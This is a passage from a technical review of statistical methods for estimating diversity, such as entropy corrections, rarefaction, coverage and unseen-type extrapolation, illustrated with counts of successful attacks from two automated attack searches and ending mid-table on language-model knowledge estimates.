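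*Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that the number of items, n, must be much larger than the number of types, S, for the plug-in estimate of entropy to be reliable in the worst case. Twice as many items as types, for example, is not enough, even if both numbers are huge, and the Miller–Madow correction does not change this.

The *Chao–Shen estimator* adjusts the entropy for types missing from the sample. It first multiplies every observed share by the estimated sample coverage, $1-f_1/n$, to leave room for unseen types. It then divides each type's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a sample of n items would include that type. A type with a 60% chance of appearing therefore counts as 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 types, which compensates for similar types that the sample missed. This gives order-1 values of 3.88 for A and 7.87 for B, slightly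 above the Miller–Madow values. Because the method uses $f_1$, the false singletons described in the previous section would inflate the estimate.

### Correcting the Gini–Simpson index

The Gini–Simpson index is easier to correct because the sample contains direct evidence of how often two draws match. A sample of n items contains n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different items. If type i appears $x_i$ times, $x_i(x_i-1)$ of those pairs match on it. The share of matching pairs is therefore

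$$\hat\lambda=\sum_i\frac{x_i(x_i-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Any two items in the sample are independent draws, so on average this share exactly equals the true $\sum_i p_i^2$ for any sample of two or more. Calculating it doesn't require knowing S. The plug-in version is too high because it also pairs each item with itself, and those pairs always match.

For search B, 224 of the 1,560 pairs match, or 14.4%, compared with 16.5% in the plug-in version. The correction raises the Hill number of order 2 from 2.65 to 2.67 for search A and from 6.06 to 6.96 for search B.

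These Hill numbers are still not exactly unbiased, because taking the inverse introduces an error. Suppose the true chance of a match is 0.15, and two samples give estimates of 0.10 and 0.20, which average to the correct value. Their inverses are 10 and 5, which average 7.5, while the true value is 6.67. In general the inverse is too high on average, and it is infinite if a small sample contains no repeats. Turning a corrected entropy into $e^H$ has a similar effect.

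Low bias also doesn't guarantee that any single estimate is close to the truth. A researcher could look at only the first two items and record 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This estimate of the chance of a match is unbiased, but it varies too much from sample to sample to be useful. The full formula varies much less, but search B's estimate is still sensitive to a single observation. If one success had belonged to the largest type instead of one of the doubletons, the corrected value would have been 6.45 instead of 6.96.

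Entropy estimators can have the same weakness. *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* describes one with very low bias that adds and subtracts large terms that nearly cancel, so small changes in the data change the result a lot. Mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, adds the variance to the squared bias, but Bastos and Montalvão argue that low bias should take priority when researchers will combine many estimates, because combining them tends to cancel random errors but not systematic ones.

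### Recent entropy estimators

Bastos and Montalvão's own estimator divides types into three groups: those not seen, those seen one to three times and those seen more often. It estimates the total probability of each group and treats the types within each of the two rarer groups as equally common. It uses the Miller–Madow estimate for the most common group, then joins the parts using a standard rule for combining entropies.

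The tests of the new method used four simulated sources with 1,000 types each and samples of 100 to 5,000 items, with 1,000 simulations per combination. When samples had fewer items than the source had types, the new method did about as well as Chao–Shen and a method based on linear programming, and all three clearly beat Miller–Madow and the plug-in estimate. With large samples, every method had low errors. One setting was tuned on a source whose types were all equally common, which was also one of the four test cases, so the other three are better evidence. For a typical attack search, the results give little reason to prefer the new method to Chao–Shen, which is simpler.

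*SENECA* (2026) proposes another estimator for small samples and also tests the NSB estimator, a Bayesian method from 2001. NSB was strong on well-sampled cases from two of eight families of simulated sources, but it was unreliable when samples were small and could not produce an estimate when every item appeared only once. *SENECA* also compares eight estimators on 58 real collections of insects, treating each collection as a complete population so that the true entropy is known. Researchers could test estimators on AI outputs in the same way, by labelling one very large sample and checking how well each estimator recovers its entropy from small subsets.

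Some samples are too sparse for any of these corrections. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested four of them on mutual information, which is calculated from entropies and measures how much one variable reveals about another. When there were more than 0.3 distinct patterns per data point, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 3.7 bits and made some estimates negative, which is impossible for mutual information. When nearly every data point had its own pattern, Chao–Shen and the other two methods left the estimates close to their maximum. These failures are harder to recognise because the estimates look plausible. Text outputs grouped by exact match are often this sparse, and grouping them into coarser types or collecting more data would help more than another correction.

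### Evenness and normalised entropy

Evenness describes how equal the abundances are, separately from the number of types. The most common measure is Pielou's J′, or *normalised entropy*, which divides entropy by its maximum:

$$J'=\frac{H}{\ln S}$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1. Search A scores 0.57 and search B scores 0.89. The score has two problems, even though it seems to allow a fair comparison between sources with different numbers of types.

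J′ depends on richness even when the data are complete. *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* (Jost, 2010) compares communities whose effective number of species is always half the actual number. J′ is 0.5 for a community of 4 species and 0.89 for one of 512.

With incomplete data, J′ also depends on sample size, because researchers divide entropy by the logarithm of *observed* richness, which grows with the sample. When search A's sample shrinks from 200 successes to the 40 imagined above, entropy falls only from 1.30 to 1.24, but ln S falls from 2.30 to 1.79. J′ rises from 0.57 to 0.69, so the same search looks more even only because it succeeded less often.

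Chao, Kubota and colleagues use a different measure, $({}^qD-1)/(S-1)$, which always runs from 0 to 1. It has the same weakness when S is the observed number. For search A at q = 1, it rises from 0.30 with 200 successes to 0.49 with 40. They therefore compare evenness only after bringing samples to the same coverage.

With a fixed taxonomy, researchers can divide entropy by the logarithm of the total number of categories, such as 34 techniques, whether or not all of them appeared. Every source then has the same denominator, and only the bias in entropy itself remains. Other papers divide by the logarithm of the number of items, which lowers the score of whichever source supplied more items. A "normalised entropy" is hard to interpret unless the paper states the denominator.

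## Rarefaction to a common size or a common coverage

Richness is harder to correct than entropy or the Gini–Simpson index, because it depends on types that never appeared in the sample. It is much easier to work out how many types the larger sample would have shown if it had been smaller. Ecologists call this calculation *rarefaction*. For the two attack searches, it means reducing A's 200 successes to 40, the number B had, and comparing the searches at that size.

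### The formula

Suppose someone picks m of A's n successes at random, without putting any back. There are $\binom{n}{m}$ ways to do this, all equally likely. The picks miss a type with $x_i$ successes only if all m of them come from the other $n-x_i$ successes, which can happen in $\binom{n-x_i}{m}$ ways. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the type is missing. One minus that is the chance that it appears, and adding these chances over all the observed types gives the average number of types in a subsample of m:

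$$\hat S(m)=\sum_i\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-x_i}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}\right]$$

For search A, with n = 200 and m = 40, the sum looks like this:

| Successes of the type in A's full sample | Chance that it appears among 40 |
|---|---|
| 110 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.991 |
| 8 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.594 |
| 3 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.361 |
| 1 (three types) | 0.200 each |
| **Total** | **5.87 types** |

B found 9 types with its 40 successes, so A goes from one type ahead to about three behind. Most of the drop in A's count comes from its rarest types. The three singletons count as three types in the full sample but add only 0.6 to the total at 40 successes.

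*The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (Hurlbert, 1971) gave this formula to replace a rougher method by Sanders, who had introduced rarefaction in 1968. Hurlbert tried both on five invented collections and found that Sanders's method overestimated the number of species by 12% to 53% in four of them.

The formula is unbiased. If the original n draws are independent, a random m of them are m independent draws from the same source, so the formula's average result over many possible samples equals the height of the source's discovery curve at m. Chao and colleagues add that no other unbiased estimator of that height varies less from sample to sample.

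Anyone who has evaluated code-writing models may recognise the formula. In such a test, a model writes n programs for one problem and c of them pass. The score *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k programs would pass, and its standard unbiased estimator is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The pass@k estimator is the rarefaction formula for a single type. The type is "passing program", c is its abundance and k is the size of the subsample. Rarefied richness at subsample size m is the sum of the pass@m scores of all the types.

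In both fields, the shortcut of putting the observed share into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a result that is too low on average, because it amounts to drawing with replacement. For the type with four successes, it gives 0.554 instead of 0.594, and over all of A's types, 5.67 instead of 5.87.

### Rarefied Hill numbers

To rarefy the other Hill numbers, we also need to know how often each type would appear in the smaller sample. The average number of types that appear exactly k times among m picks is

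$$\hat f_k(m)=\sum_i\frac{\binom{x_i}{k}\binom{n-x_i}{m-k}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

because the k picks must come from the type's own $x_i$ items and the other m − k from the rest. A type that appears k times has a share of k/m, so Chao and colleagues put these averages into Hill's formula:

$${}^q\hat D(m)=\left[\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^q\hat f_k(m)\right]^{1/(1-q)}$$

At q = 0 this reduces to the richness formula above. At q = 1 it is again a limit, equal to the exponential of the average entropy of the subsamples. At q = 2 it simplifies to

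$${}^2\hat D(m)=\frac{1}{\frac1m+\frac{m-1}{m}\hat\lambda}$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the share of matching pairs from the previous section. The term 1/m comes from pairing each item with itself, as the plug-in version does.

| Order | A, all 200 | A, rarefied to 40 | B, all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 10 | 5.87 | 9 |
| q = 1 | 3.67 | 3.35 | 7.01 |
| q = 2 | 2.65 | 2.56 | 6.06 |

B has higher diversity than A at all three orders once the sample sizes match. The crossing near q = 0.1 in the earlier diversity profiles depended on A's larger sample.

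Real data show the same pattern. Chao and colleagues compared spiders from hemlock forest plots where researchers had either cut the trees and taken them away or cut through the bark and left the trees to die in place. The logged plots yielded 252 spiders and the others 168. Rarefying the logged sample to 168 lowered its richness from 37 to 31.7, its Hill number of order 1 from 14.42 to 13.83, and its Hill number of order 2 from 6.76 to 6.68. Even after rarefaction, the logged plots had higher richness than the other plots, where 26 species were found.

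### Why one random subsample is not enough

Many researchers rarefy by picking a subsample at random, deleting the rest and counting the types that remain. With 40 successes from search A, the count would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 types, so two researchers with identical data could publish quite different numbers. Nearly all subsamples would contain between four and eight types, but roughly one in a hundred would contain nine or more and so match or exceed B's count.

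The exact formula averages over every possible subsample, so it has no noise of this kind. Averaging many random subsamples gives nearly the same result. With 1,000 subsamples, the remaining error in A's figure is about 0.04 types. This is the practical method for scores that have no formula, such as those calculated from the texts themselves.

For orders above zero, the mean of many subsamples' Hill numbers differs slightly from the Hill number of the average frequencies. Chao and colleagues prefer the latter, partly because it can be estimated accurately and partly because it keeps conversions between indices exact at every sample size. A researcher can get the same result from random subsamples by averaging their entropies or sums of squared shares, then converting the average to a Hill number.

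### What equal size distorts

Rarefaction to a common size makes a comparison fair in one sense, since neither source benefits from having supplied more items. It doesn't preserve the *size* of the difference. Take one source with 50 equally common types and another with 100. The second is twice as diverse at every order, but small samples hardly show it:

| Draws from each | Types seen, 50-type source | Types seen, 100-type source | Ratio |
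|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 31.8 | 39.5 | 1.24 |
| 200 | 49.1 | 86.6 | 1.76 |
| 500 | 50.0 | 99.3 | 1.99 |

Ten outputs can't reveal more than ten types, so a developer who doubled a model's repertoire from 50 types to 100 and checked with ten outputs per version would see an improvement of only 5%. The ranking is right on average at every sample size, but a figure such as "24% more diverse" depends on the sample size as much as on the models.

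Hurlbert quotes a warning from Yule, who in the 1940s compared the vocabularies of different authors. If one author uses twice as many different words as another in samples of n words, it doesn't follow that the first author's vocabulary is twice as large.

### Equal coverage

After 50 draws, the types already seen make up 63.6% of the 50-type source but only 39.5% of the 100-type source. The sample from the more diverse source is less complete, so comparing samples of equal size understates the difference. Comparing the sources at equal sample coverage corrects this. The 100-type source needs about 100 draws to reach 63.6%, and by then it shows 63.6 types against the other's 31.8, which restores the ratio of 2.

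Suppose a source is a mixture of two equal halves that share no types. Each half receives only half of the draws, so the mixture needs about twice as many draws to be sampled as completely as either half alone. It gets those extra draws when samples are compared at equal coverage rather than equal size. Chao and colleagues show that the expected diversity of any order follows the replication principle only when samples are standardized by coverage.

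Researchers have to estimate coverage, since they don't know the true probabilities. The method goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good. Their estimate is the quick one used earlier, $1-f_1/n$. To see where it comes from, consider how a type becomes a singleton: one of the n draws finds it and the other n − 1 miss it. The average number of singletons is therefore $n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so $f_1/n$ estimates $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. The missing mass after n draws is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$, with one more factor of $1-p_i$, so $f_1/n$ is slightly too high. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, supply the missing factor:

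$$\hat C(n)=1-a\,\frac{f_1}{n},\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{2f_2}{(n-1)f_1}$$

The factor a estimates $1-p$ for a typical rare type. It uses the doubletons because the ratio r is roughly $p/(1-p)$ for such types. The more probable they are, the more of them turn up twice.

Search A has three singletons and one doubleton among 200 successes, so its estimated coverage is 0.985. Search B has two of each among 40, which gives 0.952. To compare them, we need to know how much A must shrink before its coverage falls to B's level. The coverage of a subsample of m items is

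$$\hat C(m)=1-\sum_i\frac{x_i}{n}\cdot\frac{\binom{n-x_i}{m}}{\binom{n-1}{m}}$$

One can read this as setting aside one item to serve as the next draw. That item belongs to type i with probability $x_i/n$, and the second fraction is the chance that m picks from the remaining n − 1 items contain no other example of that type. A's coverage reaches B's level of 0.952 at about 45 successes, where the richness formula gives 6.1 types. B therefore leads by 9 types to 6.1 at equal coverage, compared with 9 to 5.87 at equal size. The two comparisons nearly agree because A's coverage at 40 successes would have been 0.948, almost the same as B's.

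They can also be far apart. Chao and Jost use Janzen's counts of beetles from two forest sites at Osa, in Costa Rica. The second-growth site supplied 976 beetles of 140 species, and the old-growth site only 237 beetles of 112 species. Of those 112 species, 84 were singletons. The estimated coverage is 92.8% for the second-growth sample and 64.6% for the old-growth one. Putting the counts into the formulas gives three very different comparisons:

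| Comparison | Second growth | Old growth | Old growth divided by second growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beetles | 140 species | 112 species | 0.8 |
| Equal size (237 beetles each) | 70.2 | 112 | 1.6 |
| Equal coverage (64.6%) | 31 (from about 55 beetles) | 112 | 3.6 |

The second-growth site looks richer in the raw counts. The ranking reverses when the samples are compared at equal size, and the gap is more than twice as large when they are compared at equal coverage. Attack searches could produce the same pattern if one search succeeds often with a few familiar tricks and the other succeeds rarely but almost always in a new way.

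### How reliable the coverage estimate is

Researchers can estimate what share of a source is missing from a sample even though they can't reliably estimate how many types are missing. Chao and colleagues explain that a tiny share of the source can contain any number of extremely rare types. These rare types make the total number of types almost impossible to estimate but hardly affect coverage.

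The estimate still needs a reasonably large sample. The same paper cites a result by Robbins that the average squared error of $1-f_1/n$ is about 1/n. The typical error is therefore one percentage point with 10,000 claims from a language model, but could be as much as 16 points with search B's 40 successes.

Very small samples can also look complete by chance. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, one search produced five real attacks, all of the same type. The sample has no singletons, so the formula gives a coverage of 100%. But if a search's most common type made up only 80% of its successes, five successes would still all be of that type about one time in three.

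Labelling errors distort comparisons more at equal coverage than at equal size. Suppose a labeller wrongly splits one attack off from B's largest type in the earlier table. B now has 10 types instead of 9, with three singletons, and its estimated coverage falls from 0.952 to 0.927. At equal size, A still has 5.87 types, so B's count rises from 1.5 to 1.7 times A's. At equal coverage, A must be reduced to about 24 successes and 4.9 types to match B's lower coverage, so B has twice as many types as A. The effect is larger because the false singleton both raises B's count and lowers A's. Chiu and Chao therefore correct the number of singletons before standardising samples by either method.

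### When the two standards disagree

The two methods usually agree on which source has greater richness. Chao and colleagues report that if the discovery curves of two sources never cross when plotted against sample size, they never cross when plotted against coverage either. If they do cross, both plots have the same number of crossings but at different points, and a comparison at a single sample size or coverage level can fall on either side of a crossing.

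For example, one source might have six equally common types, while in another, one type accounts for half of the outputs and 50 rare types account for 1% each. Five draws yield an average of 3.6 types from the first source and 3.4 from the second, so the first looks slightly richer. With 20 draws, the averages are 5.8 and 10.1. The curves cross between six and seven draws. Plotted against coverage, they cross at about 49%, which both sources reach after about four draws. Comparing by coverage therefore reveals the crossing with smaller samples. Chao and colleagues say that this is always true for richness.

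The agreement is weaker at orders 1 and 2. In the spider data, the order 2 curves never crossed when plotted against sample size but crossed twice against coverage. The differences were small, so neither set of curves supports a firm ranking of the plots by their dominant species.

Shimadzu (2018), in *On species richness and rarefaction*, concludes that either size-based or coverage-based rarefaction can show a trend in richness over time where the other shows none, and that the two can even contradict each other. Size-based rarefaction uses the same number of individuals every year, while coverage-based rarefaction uses however many are needed to reach the chosen coverage, and that number changes as the community does. Researchers who track a model's diversity across versions face the same choice and should state which standard they used before describing a trend.

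Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree recommend equal coverage over equal effort or equal size, arguing that it gives more robust results. That is good advice for a question such as "how many times more diverse is this model?", because the ratio is then meaningful. Equal size still suits the developer who will use exactly 40 attacks and has little use for the spread of types in a sample with 95% coverage.

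Either method can be applied at a range of sizes or coverages instead of just one. Hurlbert advised comparing whole curves, because results at one sample size permit only limited conclusions. A's rarefied curve lies below B's at every size from 2 to 40, so the choice of size within that range doesn't affect their ranking.

### The dispute over rarefying

Rarefaction is contentious in microbiology. Microbiologists identify microbes from fragments of DNA called reads, and the number of reads per sample varies largely for technical reasons. Researchers commonly deleted reads at random until every sample was the size of the smallest. McMurdie and Holmes (2014) called this practice "inadmissible", objecting mainly to its use in comparing relative abundances. Willis (2019), in *Rarefaction, Alpha Diversity, and Statistics*, extended the criticism to diversity indices and called rarefaction "neither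 justifiable nor necessary". Schloss (2024) has defended rarefaction.

One objection to rarefaction is that deleting reads wastes data, and Willis notes that hardly any other science handles unequal samples this way. The objection is sound against a single random subsample, but much weaker against the exact formula, which uses the abundance of every type in the full sample. Search A's extra 160 successes make its figure at 40 more precise than 40 successes alone could. But they don't make A's rarest types any more likely to appear in a sample of 40, and a report that gives only the rarefied number omits the fact that A found ten types.

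Willis's more serious objection is that rarefied richness is a poor estimate of the source's richness. In her view, a sample matters only for what it reveals about the environment it came from, and researchers should try to estimate the fixed number of types in that environment. Observed richness underestimates this number, and rarefied richness underestimates it further. The errors differ between environments, so they don't cancel in a comparison. In the even and uneven woodlands from the first section, samples of 20 trees contain 12.8 and 4.5 species on average, although both woodlands have 20 species. Anyone who treats these averages as estimates of total richness will wrongly conclude that the even woodland has more species.

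This objection also applies to equal coverage. The species in a sample of twenty trees account for about 84% of the trees in the uneven woodland, because most trees there belong to the dominant species. At the same coverage, a sample from the even woodland would contain 16.9 species on average, so the false difference in total richness becomes larger.

Willis proposes adding an estimate of the unseen types to each sample's count, calculating the total's uncertainty, and then comparing the totals. She illustrates this with two environments, the richer of which is sampled less. The raw counts rank them in the wrong order, rarefaction shows no clear difference, and her method ranks them correctly. The illustration assumes that the estimate of unseen types is good, and ecologists who use rarefaction dispute that assumption. Chao and colleagues point out that their widely used estimator gives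 only a lower bound on total richness. If both totals are lower bounds, a difference between them may be weak evidence that true richness differs. Gotelli and colleagues therefore advise estimating totals when the data are good enough and standardising the samples when they are not, as is typical for richness.

Her remaining complaint is that researchers treat rarefied values as exact. Chao and colleagues agree that these values need margins of error, which they calculate by resampling from an estimate of the whole source, including its unseen types. They warn against measuring only how much subsamples of the same data differ, because that margin shrinks to zero as m approaches n, even though the full sample still has sampling error.

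For AI outputs, the strength of the second objection depends on the claim. The claim that one model *can* produce more kinds of story than another is about the source, and rarefied counts alone don't support it. But if the claim is that 40 attacks from search B contain more types than 40 from search A, it is about batches of 40, and rarefied richness has no bias because it estimates exactly that quantity. The complaint about missing margins of error applies to both claims.

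AI researchers can usually run a model again and collect more data instead of discarding some, whereas biologists may never be able to revisit a site. The number of successes in an attack search is also a result in its own right, unlike the number of reads in a DNA sample, which depends mostly on the equipment. Anyone who rarefies attack searches should therefore report the success rates next to the rarefied figures.

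### When the smallest sample is too small

Rarefying to the smallest sample lets one unproductive source determine the sample size for all the others. If a third search with only three successes were compared with A and B, the common size would be 3. At that size, A would average 2.06 types and B 2.59, and no search could exceed 3.

Rarefying to a very small size also changes what the comparison measures. The average number of types in two draws is one plus the chance that the draws differ in type, and that chance is the Gini–Simpson index. This gives 1.63 for A and 1.86 for B. At very small sizes, rarefied richness therefore mostly measures how the outputs are divided among the common types, and rare types gain weight only as the sample size m grows. In the example with six common types, the source with 51 types had the lower rarefied richness at five draws. Chao and colleagues show that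 the full set of rarefied richness values contains the same information as the full set of Hill numbers, with m acting similarly to the order q.

Whether a common size is too low depends on how finely the researcher sorts the items. Forty successes are plenty for Tava's seven families of attack, but they can't show more than 40 of the 132 sub-techniques that Damianakis and Psounis use. The researcher can check the common size by estimating coverage there. If coverage is 95% for every source, the comparison includes nearly everything the sources commonly produce. Rarefaction has removed most of what the study was meant to measure if coverage is only 30% for some sources.

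The best solution is to collect more from the unproductive source. Chao and colleagues relay a suggestion to sample every source until it reaches the same coverage, so that the samples can be compared without rarefaction. They also plot estimated coverage against sample size, which helps researchers judge in advance how much more they need. A rule that stops sampling at a given coverage should also set a minimum sample size, because a handful of identical successes would otherwise satisfy it at once. Collecting more can take many attempts. At a success rate of 4%, search B would need about 5,000 attempts to match A's 200 successes.

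If researchers can't collect more data, it is usually better to leave the smallest sample out of the diversity comparison, as *ASPIRE* did with its rivals. With searches that have 900, 500, 300 and 5 successes, they can compare the first three at 300 and report only the success rate and the types found for the last. They should set the minimum sample size before seeing the diversity results, so that they can't choose it to exclude an inconvenient competitor. Comparing the sources in pairs, with each pair at the largest size that both samples allow, keeps more of the data. But the results don't form a single ranking, because diversity at 300 successes and diversity at 40 are different quantities.

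A compromise is to extrapolate small samples as well as rarefy large ones. Chao and colleagues set the common size at the largest sample or twice the smallest, whichever is greater, and extrapolate any smaller sample to that size. For A and B this rule gives 200, five times the size of B's sample. But Chao and colleagues consider extrapolated richness reliable only up to about double the original sample size, so 80 would be a safer common size.

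## Extrapolation to types not yet seen

Rarefaction compares two searches only up to the size of the smaller sample. A defender may also want to know what each search would find if it continued. Each search's sample provides some evidence about this, mostly from the types that appear only once or twice.

### The chance that the next item is new

Turing and Good's estimate of the missing mass, $f_1/n$, is known as Good–Turing estimation. It puts the chance that search A's next success is a new type at 3/200, or 1.5%. (Fuzzing, which tests software with streams of random inputs, uses the same estimate for the chance that the next input triggers something new.)

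The estimate $f_1/n$ is slightly too high on average. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, cite Robbins's finding that one extra observation would remove this bias. They give a standard error of about $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, and switch to an interval designed for small counts if the square root is below 2. This gives a 95% interval of 0 to 3.7% for search A and 0 to 17% for search B. For the search in *Large Empirical Case Study* that produced five attacks of one type, the estimate is zero, but the interval runs from 0 to 74%.

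Good–Turing estimation also assigns a probability to each type already seen. A type that appears $x$ times gets $(x+1)f_{x+1}/(nf_x)$. Each of A's singletons gets 0.33% instead of its observed share of 0.5%, which leaves some probability for unseen types. But the type with four successes gets zero, because no type has five. Users therefore have to smooth the counts, and Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, point out that the results depend on the smoothing method. The missing-mass estimate uses only $f_1$ from these counts, so it needs no smoothing.

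### A minimum for the number of types

New types may account for 1.5% of A's future successes, but that 1.5% could belong to two types or to two thousand. The *Chao1* estimator, which Anne Chao published in 1984, uses the doubletons to judge how thinly it is spread:

$$\hat S=S_{\text{obs}}+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If all rare types are equally rare, and each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, the numbers of types seen zero, one and two times are in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first, so $f_1^2/(2f_2)$ estimates the number of unseen types, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of types seen once and twice.

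If some types are rarer than others, the estimate is too low. The very rarest types add a lot to the number unseen but almost nothing to $f_1$ or $f_2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also lies behind Chiu and Chao's correction for false singletons, turns this into a general result about averages over many samples:

$$E[f_0]\ \ge\ \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{E[f_1]^2}{2E[f_2]}$$

Here $f_0$ is the number of unseen types. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound on average, although the estimate from a single sample can be too high.

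Search A's estimate is 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 types and search B's is 9 + 1.0 = 10.0. At 40 successes each, B had more types, 9 to A's 5.87. Both results can be true because they describe different sample sizes. Two types account for four-fifths of A's successes, so a batch of 40 includes few successes of other types, but A keeps finding rare types for a long time. B's successes are spread widely across types, and it may have already found nearly all the types it can.

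However, the estimate of 14.5 depends on only three singletons and one doubleton. If one of the singletons had been another example of A's most common type, the estimate would be 11.0. If one of the 110 successes of that type had been a new type instead, it would be 19.0. Changing one success in 200 can therefore move the estimate by about four types, nearly all of A's lead.

B's total could also be far above 10. Suppose its source includes 100 obscure types, each with a probability of 0.05%. Together they account for 5% of successes, so 40 successes would contain two of them on average, almost always as singletons. B has two singletons, as expected from such a source.

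Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues (2013), in *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice*, show that a much larger sample doesn't solve this problem. They took 26,079 DNA sequences from a soil sample, which contained 2,880 species, and constructed three imaginary communities that could have produced them, with 10,000, 100,000 and a million species. The communities' rarefaction curves were indistinguishable up to the size of the real sample. In each community, the rare species made up only 0.5% of the individuals.

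They also built communities that Chao1 ranks in the wrong order. One community had a twentieth as many species as another, but its Chao1 estimate was almost ten times higher because it had more species common enough to appear in the sample. Willis's proposal to compare estimated totals instead of rarefied counts can lead to this kind of error.

Haegeman and colleagues also calculate an upper estimate by assuming that each unseen species has only one individual in the whole community. This requires knowing the community's size. A language model can keep producing answers indefinitely, so it has no comparable size, and this method can't set an upper limit on its number of types.

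### Extrapolating a short way

Predicting the next few hundred successes is easier than predicting a total. Chao and colleagues use this formula for $m^*$ additional items:

$$\hat S(n+m^*)=S_{\text{obs}}+\hat f_0\left[1-(1-u)^{m^*}\right],\qquad u=\frac{f_1}{f_1+n\hat f_0}$$

Here $\hat f_0$ is Chao1's estimate of the number of unseen types. The quantity u is the probability of each unseen type, found by dividing the estimated missing mass equally among them. For search A this is 0.33%, the same as the Good–Turing estimate for each of A's singletons. The term in square brackets is the probability that a given unseen type appears at least once in $m^*$ draws.

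iNEXT, a free package for the statistics language R, joins this curve to the rarefaction curve and by default stops at twice the original sample. For the two searches, the joined curves give:

| Successes | Types, search A | Types, search B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.9 (rarefied) | 9 (observed) |
| 80 | 7.5 (rarefied) | 9.8 (extrapolated) |
| 200 | 10 (observed) | 10.0 (five times B's sample) |
| 400 | 12.2 (extrapolated) | 10.0 (ten times B's sample) |
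| No limit | 14.5 | 10.0 |

B still leads at 80 successes, the furthest point at which both figures are within the usual limit. The curves meet at about 200, but B's 40 successes are far too few to extrapolate to that point.

Chao and colleagues explain that the limit exists because the formula treats Chao1's minimum as if it were the true total. This hardly matters in a short extrapolation, since extremely rare types would seldom appear anyway. In a long one, they account for a growing share of the discoveries, so the predicted curve levels off too soon.

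Higher orders are much easier to extrapolate because rare types affect them less. Chao and colleagues consider it safe to extend orders 1 and 2 to an unlimited sample. At order 2, search B would reach 6.76 with 200 successes, compared with A's 2.65. Almost all the uncertainty about which search is more diverse in the long run is therefore about richness.

### The Good–Toulmin series

Another method predicts new types without estimating a total. It began with butterflies. In the early 1940s the naturalist Corbet returned from two years of trapping in Malaya with 118 species that he had caught once, 74 that he had caught twice, 44 that he had caught three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a simple series:

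$$\hat U(t)=tf_1-t^2f_2+t^3f_3-t^4f_4+\cdots$$

The extrapolation factor t is the size of the new sample divided by the size of the original one. The series comes from the probability that a type is missing from the original sample but appears in the new one. For a type that appears λ times on average in the original sample, these two events have probabilities $e^{-\lambda}$ and $1-e^{-t\lambda}$. Expanding the second gives $t\lambda-(t\lambda)^2/2!+(t\lambda)^3/3!-\cdots$. Multiplying this by $e^{-\lambda}$ gives t times the chance that the type appeared once in the original sample, minus t² times the chance that it appeared twice, and so on. Summing over all types replaces these chances with the expected values of $f_1$, $f_2$ and the rest.

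For Corbet, t = 1, and the series gives 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015), which recounts this example, shows that for t up to 1 the typical error is at most about $t\sqrt n$ types. An error of that size is acceptable for thousands of butterflies but not for a typical attack search. The series predicts −2 new types for search A and −1 for search B if each search doubles its sample.

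Beyond a doubling of the sample (t > 1), the series fails even with large samples. The weight grows by a factor of t with each term, so the largest weights fall on types already seen many times, which provide almost no information about unseen ones. If Corbet had asked about four more years (t = 2), the 15 columns of his published table would have given an estimate of 8,388 new species. With only the first 14 columns, the estimate would have been −188,220.

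Simply cutting the series short does not work, because the answer depends on where one cuts. But the error tends to change sign from one cut to the next, so averaging over many cut-off points cancels much of it. This is how Orlitsky and colleagues explain a method that Efron and Thisted introduced in 1976 to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew. The method multiplies the weight on $f_s$ by the chance of getting at least s heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t):

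$$h_s=-(-t)^s\,P\!\left(\text{Bin}\left(k,\tfrac{1}{1+t}\right)\ge s\right)$$

The second factor shrinks quickly as s grows and is zero for s above k, so common types have little or no effect on the estimate. For Corbet's table at t = 2, a cut-off of k = 7 gives 122 new species and k = 8 gives 136. Both are plausible given the estimate of 75 for t = 1.

Orlitsky and colleagues measure the error as a fraction of nt, the largest possible number of new types. They prove that smoothed estimators keep the average squared error to about $n^{-1/t}$ for any source, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. Prediction is therefore possible only up to a factor t proportional to the logarithm of n, so doubling the range requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand items to a million. *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) notes that Valiant and Valiant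 reached the same range independently by a different route.

*Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) gives a more exact rate for a fixed factor t above 1. Apart from logarithmic terms, the best possible squared error falls as $n^{-2/(t+1)}$, so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as much data at t = 3 and ten billion times as much at t = 9. Real sources may be easier than the worst case, but a researcher can't tell from the sample alone whether theirs is easier.

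### KnowSum's estimates of what models know

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li and colleagues, June 2025) applies the smoothed series to language models. Its method, KnowSum, is to ask a model the same question many times, discard invalid answers, group the rest into types, count how many types appeared once, twice and so on, and estimate how many more would appear in further queries. The extrapolation factor is always 100. Cross-validation selects the cut-off k from 6, 8 and 10.

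For the main test, nine models received 30,000 requests each to list 20 mathematical theorems. These are the results under the stricter rule, which accepts only names containing the word "theorem":

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Seen share |
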